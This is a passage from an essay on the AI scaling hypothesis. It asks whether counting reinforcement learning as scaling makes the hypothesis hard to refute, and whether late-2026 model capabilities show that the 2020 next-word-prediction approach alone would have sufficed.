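Counting reinforcement learning as scaling changes what would refute the hypothesis. The GPT-3 paper treated it as a different approach that might be needed because scaling prediction would run into limits, so its importance today would support the sceptics. Amodei defines scaling more broadly, so that any objective that keeps improving with compute confirms the hypothesis. He says that the memo was always this broad, and his examples from the period include game-playing systems, but nobody can check without the text.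 Kaplan's reasoning makes the hypothesis even harder to refute. Asked what would convince him that the curve was changing, he said that whenever scaling had seemed broken, "it was because we were doing it wrong". That is a sensible first guess for an engineer with a faulty training run, but as a general rule it leaves very little that could count as failure.

In 2023 Amodei told Patel that models were only starting on relatively simple proofs. The strongest models of late 2026 have proved famous open theorems and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is strong evidence that neural networks can go far beyond GPT-3 without designers building in grammar or a model of the world, and against the expectation that such systems would "forever resemble GPT-2". It is much weaker evidence that the 2020 method of predicting the next word with ever larger networks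 and more text would have been enough. Developers have since added human feedback, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, text written by other models, software tools and time to reason before answering, usually several at once. Separating their effects from that of scale would require training a model by the methods of 2020 with the compute of 2026, and no laboratory is known to have done so.
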